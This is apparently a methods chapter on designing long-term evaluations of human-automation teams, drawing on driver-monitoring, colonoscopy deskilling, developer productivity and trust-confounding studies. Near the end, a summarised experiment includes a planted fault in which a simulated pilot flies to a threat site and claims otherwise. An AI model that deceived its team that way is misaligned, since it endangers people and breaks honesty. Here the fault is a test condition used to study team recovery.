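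At the time, Autopilot used small turning forces on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was paying attention. If it detected none, it displayed a grey icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver didn't respond, typically within about 15 seconds, it displayed a red icon and sounded a tone, then more tones. Finally, the car slowed down and the driver couldn't use Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The driver could end the sequence by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it.

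| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts (total number) | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26 per cent, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 per cent. A manufacturer could truthfully include only the second figure in a safety report, and anyone who saw it alone would probably conclude that drivers had become more attentive. The raw counts changed by different amounts, with reminders up 39 per cent and escalations down 76 per cent, because they are not adjusted for how far each person drove with Autopilot on.

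Camera footage helps to explain why the two rates moved apart. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings became unpleasant. Mueller and colleagues coded what drivers did from ten seconds before each warning until ten seconds after it. Around initial reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between weeks one and four. Glances away from the road and activities unrelated to driving each rose by nine points. Drivers still took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel, but they took their hands off again about a second sooner once the warning ended.

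The rise in initial reminders may understate the change. In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 per cent of warnings, and were presumably not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. By the fourth week this was true of only 43 per cent. These shares, applied to the rates in the table, imply that reminders to drivers with both hands off the wheel rose from about 52 to about 189 per 1,000 miles. This is a rough estimate, because the footage did not always show the driver's hands, but it suggests that many early warnings came from unfamiliarity with the sensor and most later ones from drivers letting go.

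This doesn't prove that the drivers were less safe in week four. Mueller and colleagues point out that long lapses of attention carry a higher crash risk than short ones, so replacing a few long lapses with many short ones could be an improvement. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary by the insurer-funded institute that took part in the research, describes the effect on safety as hard to measure. It adds that if short lapses become frequent enough, the attentive moments between them have little value. The researchers did not code whole trips, so they can't say how much of the driving was inattentive.

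The sample was also small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The fall in escalations could be anywhere from 23 to 83 per cent. Still, the increase in inattention fits other evidence. For example, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) reports a Volvo trial in which two of the three groups grew more distracted over a month.

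The Tesla footage also suggests one possible reason why warnings increased among Cooper and colleagues' commuters. When drivers can learn to satisfy a warning system, evaluators need to measure the behaviour the warnings are meant to detect, as well as the warnings themselves.

### When people change in different directions

Averages can mislead in a similar way. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) invited six blind people to a museum once a week for three weeks, where a suitcase-shaped robot guided them for about an hour each time. When people or objects blocked the way, participants could speak up themselves or press a button to have the robot ask others to move or help. The researchers recorded how often participants left the talking to the robot.

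| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 48% |
| Week 2 | 57.1% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 77% |
| Week 3 | 12.5% | 92.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 77% |

The average rose and then appeared to level off at 77 per cent because, between the second and third weeks, a 45-point fall in P1's share largely cancelled out a 35-point rise in P6's. Only three participants had settled, and their shares couldn't rise further because they had reached 100 per cent.

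The reasons also differed. P4 was shy about calling out to strangers and delegated every time. P1 valued doing things independently and used the robot's voice mainly in the second week, when the museum was noisy. That session also took place on a different floor from the other two. P1's 57 per cent may therefore reflect the noise more than a change in preference, and the two are hard to separate with only three sessions.

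Participants also learned to interpret the robot's behaviour. P2 learned that its small back-and-forth movements meant it was looking for a way through, and waited instead of stepping in. P6 found a new use for a button that described the surroundings, pressing it after obstacle alerts to help decide whether to intervene. Neither change would have appeared in a count of successful journeys. If the museum were choosing a default setting for the robot, the differences between participants would matter more than the average, since P4 would want it to speak up and P1 would want to be asked.

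### Measures that stay the same

When a measure barely changes, an evaluator needs to know whether people stayed the same or the measure could not have detected a change. Lim and colleagues asked users of the robot barista about their negative attitudes towards robots when they joined and again at the end. The average went from 2.39 to 2.40 on a five-point scale, which the researchers took as confirmation that the questionnaire measures a stable trait. If so, it was a poor choice for detecting the effect of six weeks with one particular robot.

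Trust in this robot barista would have been more informative. The researchers planned to measure it after every third coffee, but received only 12 responses from eight people, too few to describe how it changed, so they had usable trust scores only from the end of the study. Of the 53 people who joined, 21 completed both the first and last surveys, and those who disliked the robot may have been more likely to leave. The six-week study therefore can't show whether trust rose, fell or stayed the same.

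*Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* provides better evidence of stability. Twenty-eight people aged 20 to 72 took part in two driving-simulator studies a year apart. In each study, they took two automated drives and pressed a lever to report their discomfort continuously on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average scores for each drive correlated at between .62 and .82 across the year, so people who were relatively uncomfortable the first time were usually among the more uncomfortable the second time.

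If discomfort depends strongly on the person, a designer may learn a good deal from one careful session and need not ask the same people every month. However, a correlation describes people's relative positions, so it would be just as high if everyone's discomfort had fallen by 20 points. The participants also had a year's break between the two simulator studies, so the result supports stability over time without regular use of the system. It does not show what a year of daily automated driving would do.

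### Watching until the measure levels off

One rule for choosing the length of a study is to continue until the most important measure stops changing. This rule is useful because it adapts to the system and its users. Two weeks might be enough for cruise control, but a team that meets a difficult case once a month will need much longer.

The rule works best if the evaluator defines "levelled off" in advance. The definition could reasonably be three successive waves that differ by less than the smallest change that would affect the decision. For the drug-dosing system, if a five-point fall in error detection would prompt retraining, variation of one or two points between waves can count as stable. The evaluator should also check the results for individuals or teams, because the average may stay flat while they move in opposite directions, as happened in the museum.

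The main risk is assuming that behaviour has stopped changing when the change has only paused. In the Tesla study, the rate of initial reminders hardly changed between the third and fourth weeks, from 328 to 331 per 1,000 miles, but Mueller and colleagues say they don't know whether behaviour had stabilised by then. Similarly, Anthropic says that interruptions of the coding agent may be levelling off among the most experienced users, but that there are too few of those users to be sure.

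Slow change is particularly easy to mistake for no change. In the power-law example, the person improves by less than one second between the sixteenth and seventeenth attempts, which ordinary variation would hide. But by the sixty-fourth attempt, the time has fallen by about a third, from 44 seconds to 29. Comparing widely spaced waves makes such a trend easier to see. A pause can also have an outside cause, such as a quiet summer in which nurses see few unusual prescriptions.

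Different effects level off at different times. Nurses may reach their best speed with the dosing system in a month, which is also when they may begin to lose practice at working without it. A study that stopped when speed leveled off would end just as deskilling became possible. One inexpensive precaution is to stop the frequent measurements at that point and schedule a single follow-up several months later that includes an unaided test.

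### Counting hours of exposure

Rare failures need a different rule, because nothing levels off while everyone waits for one. What matters is exposure, the total time during which the failure could happen and someone would notice it. If failures occur independently at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing at least one is:

P = 1 − e^(−rate × hours)

A two-hour demonstration has a 0.2 per cent chance of showing a failure that occurs on average once per 1,000 hours. Watching for 1,000 hours raises the chance to only 63 per cent, because some periods of that length contain no failures while others contain two or three. It takes about 3,000 hours to reach 95 per cent. Ten teams that each use the system for 40 hours a week would reach that total in 7.5 weeks.

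Seeing a failure once is a modest goal, since one event says little about how well people usually cope with it.

| Goal, with 95% probability | Hours needed | Weeks for ten teams |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failure | 3,000 | 7.5 |
| At least two failures | 4,740 | 12 |
| At least five failures | 9,150 | 23 |

The formula depends on several assumptions. The expected rate has to be about right, but before a system enters service it is often little more than an informed guess. The hours have to be spent in conditions where the failure could occur. If lane centring fails only where road markings have faded, hours on a freshly painted motorway don't count. People also have to notice and report the failure, which is doubtful if it is a slightly wrong dose that nobody checks.

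Independence and a constant rate are often the weakest assumptions. In the Tesla study, ten of the 14 drivers never had a lockout and one had 12. Suppose a failure affects only one team in ten, because of how that team works, but happens to that team once every 100 hours. The average across all teams is still one failure per 1,000 hours, but ten randomly chosen teams might not include an affected one, so the chance of seeing a failure in 3,000 hours drops from 95 to about 63 per cent. Spreading the same hours over 100 teams, at 30 hours each, raises it to 93 per cent.

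Watching many teams for a week each would be better than watching fewer teams for longer if the hazard depends on who uses the system, but it would be a poor way to find a hazard that develops with use. A failure that appears only when drivers have grown complacent might have a rate close to zero in the first month and a much higher one in the sixth, so adding more beginners to the study would not reveal it.

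An evaluator can therefore set the total number of hours from the exposure calculation, and keep each team in the study until the slowest effect that matters to the decision has had time to develop. The hospital might need 3,000 hours for a good chance of seeing a rare dosing failure, and expect nurses' checking habits to take six months to settle. Ten teams working full-time would then reach 3,000 hours in less than two months, but should continue for the full six.

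## Choosing a study design that can explain a change

Suppose ten teams use the drug-dosing system for six months, and the nurses catch fewer wrong doses at the end than at the start. The system may have made them less careful, but the hospital may also have lost experienced staff or admitted sicker patients in those months. An evaluator can't separate these explanations using data from the ten teams alone. To say what the system caused, the evaluator needs an estimate of what would have happened without it. Study designs differ mainly in where that estimate comes from.

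| Design | Question it answers | Cost | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel without controls | How do the same people change as they use the system? | Moderate, with staff needed at every wave | Anything else that changes in the same months |
| Before-and-after comparison | Was the average different once the system arrived? | Low if records exist | A trend already under way, or another event |
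| Interrupted time series | Did the level or trend break when the system arrived? | Low with routine data, otherwise high | Another event at about the same time |
| Long randomised trial | What did the system cause over this period? | High | People refuse, leave or ignore their assigned condition |
| Staggered introduction across sites | What did the system cause at sites that started on different dates? | Moderate if a roll-out is already planned | Calendar trends and a small number of sites |
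| Retrospective use of logs | How did use and output change among many people? | Low once the owner grants access | People choose how much to use the system |
| Extended case study | How and why did this team change? | High for each site | Other teams may differ |
| Simulated users | What would follow if people behaved as assumed? | Low | The assumptions may be wrong |

A simple before-and-after comparison is easily misled by an existing trend. If nurses' error detection was already falling by one point a month, the average for the three months after the system arrived will be three points lower than for the three months before, even if the system changed nothing. An interrupted time series uses each month's figure separately, in a model such as:

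Y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·D(t)·(t − t₀)

Here D is 0 before the introduction date t₀ and 1 afterwards. The existing trend is b, any sudden jump is c and any change in the slope is d. In the example, b would account for the whole fall. But if the hospital cut staff in the week the system arrived, the effect of the cuts could still be mistaken for an effect of the system.

A randomised trial deals with both problems, because trends and staff cuts affect both groups, but it is difficult to keep going for months. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbot trials lasting three to twelve weeks. It warns that participants drop out, that only some kinds of people volunteer, and that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations.

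An extended case study is better at explaining how a change came about. One example is the research on Auto-GCAS, a system that takes control of a fighter aircraft to stop it hitting the ground. In a hospital, interviews might reveal that nurses stopped checking doses after a particular update, but they can't show how often the same thing would happen in other hospitals.

### Six sites switched on in turn

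Few managers would agree to withhold a system from half their sites for a year, but most cannot train every site at once. A study can use that delay by staggering the system's introduction. For example, a hospital group with six sites could measure all of them for three months, then switch the system on at two more sites every three months, in random order.

| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
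|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites A and B | Off | On, first quarter of use | On, second quarter | On, third quarter |
| Sites C and D | Off | Off | On, first quarter | On, second quarter |
| Sites E and F | Off | Off | Off | On, first quarter |

In months 4–6, the evaluator compares the change since baseline at A and B with that at the other four sites. In months 7–9, E and F are still off, so they serve as controls for the other sites.

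The comparison has to be between sites in the same months, because most of the "on" data come from late in the year and most of the "off" data from early in it. Suppose the system has no effect, but every site gets busier and the share of wrong doses that nurses catch falls from 90 per cent to 87, 84 and then 81. The average is 88 per cent with the system off and 83 per cent with it on. An evaluator who ignored the calendar would blame the system for a five-point fall. The usual remedy is to give each site and each quarter its own intercept:

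Y(site, quarter) = site + quarter + effect × on + error

The quarter intercepts absorb whatever happened to all the sites at once, and the estimated effect is correctly zero.

This model can still fail when the effect grows with use. Suppose the system lowers detection by two points in a site's first quarter of use, four in the second and six in the third. When sites C and D start using the system, they lose two points, but A and B lose a further two points in the same months, so a comparison between the two pairs shows no effect. The model combines such comparisons with valid ones and would estimate a loss of one point, although the true average over all the quarters of use is 3.3. The solution is to use as controls only sites that have not yet started using the system.

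With that restriction, the 12-month study provides direct evidence about only the first six months of use, because by the time A and B reach their third quarter of use, no site is still without the system. The evaluator can estimate the effect in that quarter by assuming that starting the system has the same effect at E and F as it had at the earlier sites. This is risky if the later sites learned from the earlier ones or received a newer version. Waiting until month 13 to start the system at E and F would avoid the assumption.

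Six sites are also very few. There are 90 ways to assign them in pairs to three starting dates, so even the most striking possible result would occur by chance about once in 90 times. Including more nurses from the same sites would make each site's average more precise, but would not make up for one site having an unusual year.

### Unaided detection in Polish colonoscopy

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong when sites introduce AI at the same time. The study examined four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the AI then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors continued to do some colonoscopies unaided and could not choose which.

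The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In the three months before the AI arrived, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). In unaided examinations during the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

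The fall in detection has several rival explanations. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

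Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study lacks data on withdrawal time, the time doctors spend inspecting the bowel as they pull the instrument out. The second period also had more men, which should have raised detection, and slightly younger patients, which should have lowered it. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the centre with the highest rate fell furthest, by about 12 points from 39.7 per cent, but it is a weaker explanation for the fall at all four centres.

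The centres introduced the AI within 19 days of one another, so none was still working without it when the screening programme was suspended. If two had waited until spring, their detection rates in January and February would have shown the effect of the suspension alone. An interrupted time series would have helped less, because the suspension began within six weeks of the AI's introduction.

The study also raises a problem for randomised trials. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients with AI and 22.4 per cent without it. A trial that compared only these groups would favour the AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Yet both figures are below the 28.4 per cent found before AI was introduced. If using AI on Monday makes a doctor less watchful without it on Tuesday, Tuesday's results do not represent ordinary care. Lee, Ajaykumar and colleagues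 (2023), in *An Introduction to Causal Inference Methods for Observational Human-Robot Interaction Research*, call this a carryover effect. Randomising doctors or sites instead of days would avoid it, but would require many more of them.

### Testing during use or after removal

A Norwegian follow-up found no deskilling, but it measured unaided performance at a different time. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

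| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked unaided. That is plausible, but the Norwegian result is not precise enough to rule out a lasting loss. For both groups, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors were also still learning. On average, 17 months separated their unaided examinations before AI from those after removal, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden some deskilling.

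The same difficulty affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, but doctors may improve over three years for many reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one by Budzyń and colleagues, who describe their work as a source of hypotheses, not proof. The evidence so far justifies testing for deskilling but is too weak to justify assuming that it happens.

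Before scheduling an unaided test, an evaluator should decide whether immediate or lasting loss of skill matters. Testing nurses without the dosing system while they still use it routinely shows how they would cope if it failed tomorrow. Testing them after several weeks without it shows whether their skills recover, which matters more to a hospital planning to retire the system.

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. The two recommendations can interfere, because practice helps people keep the skill the audit is meant to measure. A hospital that tests nurses every week may find no deskilling and wrongly conclude that nurses elsewhere, who never practise without the AI, are safe too. Quarterly tests would affect the result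 less. Simulated prescriptions are safer than real ones, but each test should be equally hard and nurses should not have seen the answers. In the six-site design, nurses at every site should take the same test each quarter, including those at sites that don't yet have the system.

### Developers who would not work without AI

Unaided tests also depend on people agreeing to take them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 and then struggled to repeat it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the original trial, which recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each one.

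Participants expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut that time by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. Interviews or a survey would have suggested that AI saved time.

The new experiment began in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 others. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust its results.

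| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they were keeping some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The researchers think higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the increase in refusals, but they had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed.

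Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose AI saves 10 per cent of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60 per cent on the other half, which are equally long. The average saving is 35 per cent, but if the developer keeps the second half out of the experiment, the results will show a saving of only 10 per cent. METR (2026) therefore regards its late-2025 estimates as a likely lower bound on the speed-up.

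Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop people from withholding individual tasks. But even more of them would decline to take part, and the results would be less precise. Shorter experiments with better pay might persuade more people to join. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave everyone the same task and randomly assigned them a newer or an older AI model. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so the pilot can't show how much AI improves on unaided work or whether people have lost skill. An organisation that will need those answers should schedule unaided tests from the day it introduces a system, while people still find working without it normal.

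### 802 developers who started at different times

Company logs avoid the problem of refusal because developers work as they normally would. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

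Developers had started using AI at different times, so the researchers could analyse the logs as a staggered introduction. Their estimates depended heavily on how they accounted for calendar time.

| Comparison | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|
| Company average, April 2026 against early 2025 | 109% |
| Each developer with and without AI, with one adjustment for the period after the goal | 42% |
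| The same, with an adjustment for every calendar month | 22% |
| Only developers who had not yet started as controls | 14–18%, not statistically significant |

The three lower figures are calculated as if the effect were a single step, although the gain grew as developers used AI more. Allowing for that growth as well as for calendar months, He and colleagues estimate a 46 per cent increase by April 2026. The monthly adjustments may also remove too much, because they absorb any benefit that reached everyone at once, such as automated code review, which developers received whether or not they used AI. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output of pull requests by between 1.5 and 2.09, and that they can't narrow the range with their data.

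Comparing companies can help measure benefits that everyone in a company shares. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools on different dates. They found that coding productivity rose but output did not rise as much, partly because code review became a bottleneck. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes similar research, in which developers with AI wrote much more code but their releases of new software did not increase as much.

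He and colleagues observed the same strain on reviewers. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and the share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The company's chosen measure did not capture this. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but that figure would not include defects that nobody had yet found.

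These results don't contradict METR's first trial, which measured the time per task with earlier tools on mature projects. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gain in older code was also small, about 12 per cent, and not statistically significant. The trial gives firmer evidence of cause for the tasks it covered. The logs show slow changes that a trial of individual tasks would miss, but it is less certain what caused them.

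### When trust, use and performance affect one another

Part of that doubt arises because developers chose how much to use AI. The heaviest users produced about three times as many pull requests as before, while light users gained nothing. Heavy use may have raised output, but more productive developers may also have found more uses for AI.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary household robot that has an optional feature for following its owner from room to room. Owners who trust robots are more likely to turn the feature on, and would probably engage more with the robot even without it. Trust is then a confounder, a common cause that can make the feature seem to increase engagement even if it doesn't. If owners decide only once whether to use the feature, the evaluator can account for trust by comparing owners who have similar levels of it.

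Repeated decisions are harder to analyse because trust also results from earlier use. A nurse who trusts the dosing system uses it more, sees it perform well and then trusts it more. Suppose a study gives the system to 100 of 200 nurses at random in month 1, then lets all 200 choose whether to use it in month 2.

| Month 1 | Trust afterwards | Nurses | Use it in month 2 | Don't use it in month 2 |
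|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the system | High | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Used the system | Low | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Did not use it | High | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Did not use it | Low | 60 | 15 | 45 |

Suppose also that a nurse with low trust who isn't using the system in month 2 catches 90 per cent of wrong doses. High trust lowers this by 10 percentage points, because trusting nurses check less, and using the system in month 2 lowers it by another five. If all the nurses used the system in both months, 80 per cent would have high trust and they would catch 77 per cent of wrong doses on average. If none used it, 40 per cent would have high trust and they would catch 86 per cent. The true effect of two months' use is therefore to lower the catch rate by nine points.

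Both of the usual analyses misestimate the loss. Comparing the 65 nurses who used the system in both months with the 55 who never did gives a loss of 12.4 points, which is too large because trusting nurses were more likely to choose the system in month 2. Comparing only nurses with the same level of trust underestimates the loss, at five points, because it removes the harm that the first month's use did by raising trust.

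Adjusting for trust can even create a false effect. Suppose experienced nurses are slower to trust the system and better at catching errors. Nurses who still distrust it after a month of use are then more likely to be experienced than nurses who distrust it but haven't tried it. Among nurses with low trust, those who had used the system would catch more errors even if using it made no difference.

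Causal methods for time-varying exposure treat trust as both a result of earlier use and a cause of later use. One of them, inverse probability weighting, gives each nurse a weight of one divided by the probability of the nurse's choice, given their trust at the time. In the example, three-quarters of high-trust nurses chose the system in month 2, so each of the 60 who had also used it in month 1 counts as 1.33 nurses. Only a quarter of low-trust nurses chose it, so each of the five who had also used it in month 1 counts as four. The weighted group contains 80 high-trust and 20 low-trust nurses, as if everyone who used the system in month 1 had continued. The same weighting restores the group that never used the system to its original 40 high-trust and 60 low-trust nurses. The difference between the two weighted groups is nine points, the correct answer. A related method, the g-formula, predicts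 trust and then performance under each pattern of use, and averages the results.

Both methods need a measurement of trust before each decision about use, which is a strong reason to plan waves around those decisions. The methods also assume that the evaluator has measured every important common cause of use and performance. Lee and colleagues point out that a survey is a noisy measure of trust, so adjusting for survey scores may leave some confounding.

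The methods also fail if nearly everyone makes the same choice. If only one high-trust nurse in a hundred declined the system, that nurse would count as a hundred nurses. A similar difficulty arose for He and colleagues in early 2026, when only 36 developers in their analysis were still working without AI. If an employer can randomise some of the decisions, for example by switching the system off on randomly chosen days, the evaluator can rely less on these assumptions.

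### Simulated users

The 200 nurses are very simple simulated users. Their data come from explicit rules, so an evaluator can check whether an analysis recovers the right answer. An evaluator can test a whole study the same way before recruiting anyone, by generating data for six sites with a known five-point fall, adding a busy winter and a few resignations, and running the planned analysis a thousand times. If the analysis misses the fall in most runs, the study needs more sites.

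Language models can simulate more elaborate users, and Mitchell and colleagues list such simulations as a third source of long-term data, alongside trials and field studies. A simulated nurse could complete a year of exchanges with the dosing system in an afternoon, which might reveal that the system loses track of old instructions or contradicts its earlier advice. Engineers can confirm these software faults directly.

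Simulation is less useful for studying how people change. A simulated nurse loses skill only if the programmer specifies the loss or the language model imitates what others have written about deskilling, and neither is evidence of how quickly a real nurse forgets how to calculate a dose.

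## Measuring the same team repeatedly and analysing the results

To find out how quickly nurses lose a skill, an evaluator has to measure real nurses the same way several times. One kind of measure is rarely enough. If nurses using the drug-dosing system catch fewer wrong doses after a year, the evaluator can't tell from that figure alone whether they check less often, have more patients or no longer warn one another about the system's mistakes.

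*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) advises military testers to assess a team's capabilities and how its members interact, as well as what they achieve. It warns that mission outcomes alone do not reveal a team's vulnerabilities. In its example, a drone looks for survivors in a collapsed building and alerts a robot, which pulls them out and takes them to a medic. The team could save everyone in an exercise even if the robot missed half the alerts, as long as the medic noticed them, but the same weakness could lead to deaths at a larger site.

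### What to measure and how often

In their review *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams*, Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues (2023) found more than 150 measures of teamwork, far more than any long study could collect. Seven layers of measurement cover most needs. For the hospital, a reasonable starting schedule would be:

| Layer | What to record | How often | How collection can change behaviour |
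|---|---|---|---|
| Task outcomes | Share of wrong doses caught, time per prescription | Continuously, with monthly totals | People concentrate on whatever the hospital counts |
| Reliance and overrides | Doses accepted, changed or calculated by hand | Continuously, from logs | Nurses may override less if managers can see who did it |
| Communication | Who warns whom, and whether anyone had to ask | One week per quarter | People choose their words, or talk elsewhere |
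| Workload | One rating at the end of a shift | Three shifts per quarter | The question adds to the work |
| Trust | Three questions, with a longer questionnaire twice a year | Monthly | Questions make people think about the system's faults, and some repeat their old answers |
| Recovery from injected faults | Whether and how soon the team notices a planted error | Once per quarter | Nurses grow watchful and get extra practice |
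| Incidents | Errors that reached a patient, and near misses | Every time | Fear of blame reduces reporting, and safety campaigns increase it |

The schedule rarely collects data that take up nurses' attention, but collects other data often. Communication data are a special case. They are easy to record, but Hidalgo and colleagues describe them as difficult to analyse, though abundant and informative. A researcher can read one week of messages closely but may never open a year of recordings.

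Incident reports need to be checked against a second source. If reports of wrong doses double, nurses may be making more errors or reporting more of them. A pharmacist can help to distinguish the two by checking 200 randomly chosen prescriptions each quarter. If the error rate in these checks stays level while the reports double, reporting has probably changed.

Repeated questionnaires tire people. Brandmaier and colleagues point out that participants can get used to a test or bored with it, which changes how reliable their scores are. One remedy is to ask fewer questions. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* reports an experiment in which researchers questioned teams of two people and one software agent after every round. They cut a six-item trust scale to four items to save time and limit the disruption.

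Another remedy is a planned missing data design, the subject of *Optimal planned missing data design for linear latent growth curve models*. The hospital could divide a long questionnaire into three parts and give each nurse two of them, chosen at random, at each wave. Because the omitted part is random, the missing answers make the results less precise but do not bias them.

An evaluator can also test whether measuring teams changes their behaviour by randomly assigning half of them to answer the trust questions monthly and the other half quarterly. If the monthly group overrides the system more often in the logs, the questions have probably made those nurses more sceptical.

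### Which overrides were correct?

Logs are only useful if everyone agrees on what is being counted. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, list five behaviours that indicate trust: complying with a recommendation, delegating a task, intervening, relying on the system, and the time taken to respond to an alert. They define reliance as not trying to override the automation, even when it makes mistakes, but in their experiment they measured it as the time the automation was switched on. A nurse who leaves the dosing system on all day but checks every dose relies on it heavily by the second definition, and perhaps hardly at all by the first. An evaluator should choose one definition before the first wave and keep it.

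A count of overrides is also ambiguous unless someone establishes when the system was wrong. Suppose the pharmacist reviews 1,000 doses in month 1 and another 1,000 in month 12, and finds that the system proposed 20 wrong doses in each month.

| | Month 1 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| All overrides | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Overrides when the system was wrong | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
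| Overrides when the system was right | 82 of 980 (8.4%) | 28 of 980 (2.9%) |

Part of the fall from 10 to 4 per cent reflects greater efficiency, since nurses now reject fewer correct doses. But they also let eight wrong doses through instead of two. Separating overrides of correct doses from overrides of wrong ones shows whether trust has become better calibrated or has only grown.

Workload can change these figures too. In the experiment by Ranes and colleagues, pilots were more likely to accept a prompt to switch on the automation when they reported a higher workload. If nurses accept more of the system's doses in January, they may trust it more, or they may be busier because the ward is full of flu patients. Workload ratings from the same weeks help to distinguish between these explanations.

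### Planting faults to test recovery

Serious failures are rare in ordinary work, so a team can go months without showing how it would cope with one. Evaluators can plant faults to find out. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarises three experiments with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft, and in the last one researchers planted faults. A navigator, a pilot and a photographer had to photograph targets on the ground and could communicate only by text. In 20 teams, students were the navigator and photographer, and a trained experimenter in another room imitated a software pilot with a limited vocabulary.

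| Fault | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automation failure | A display lost or garbled information, such as the next waypoint | Teams overcame more of these failures as the missions went on |
| Autonomy failure | The pilot misunderstood teammates or did not anticipate their needs | Teams overcame fewer of these failures as the missions went on |
| Cyber-attack | The pilot flew to a site known to be a threat and claimed otherwise | Teams performed poorly |

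The researchers recorded whether a team overcame each planted fault within a time limit. Only these results showed that the teams were getting worse at dealing with a teammate who misunderstood them. Overall performance rose across the missions, and team members increasingly volunteered information instead of waiting for someone to ask.

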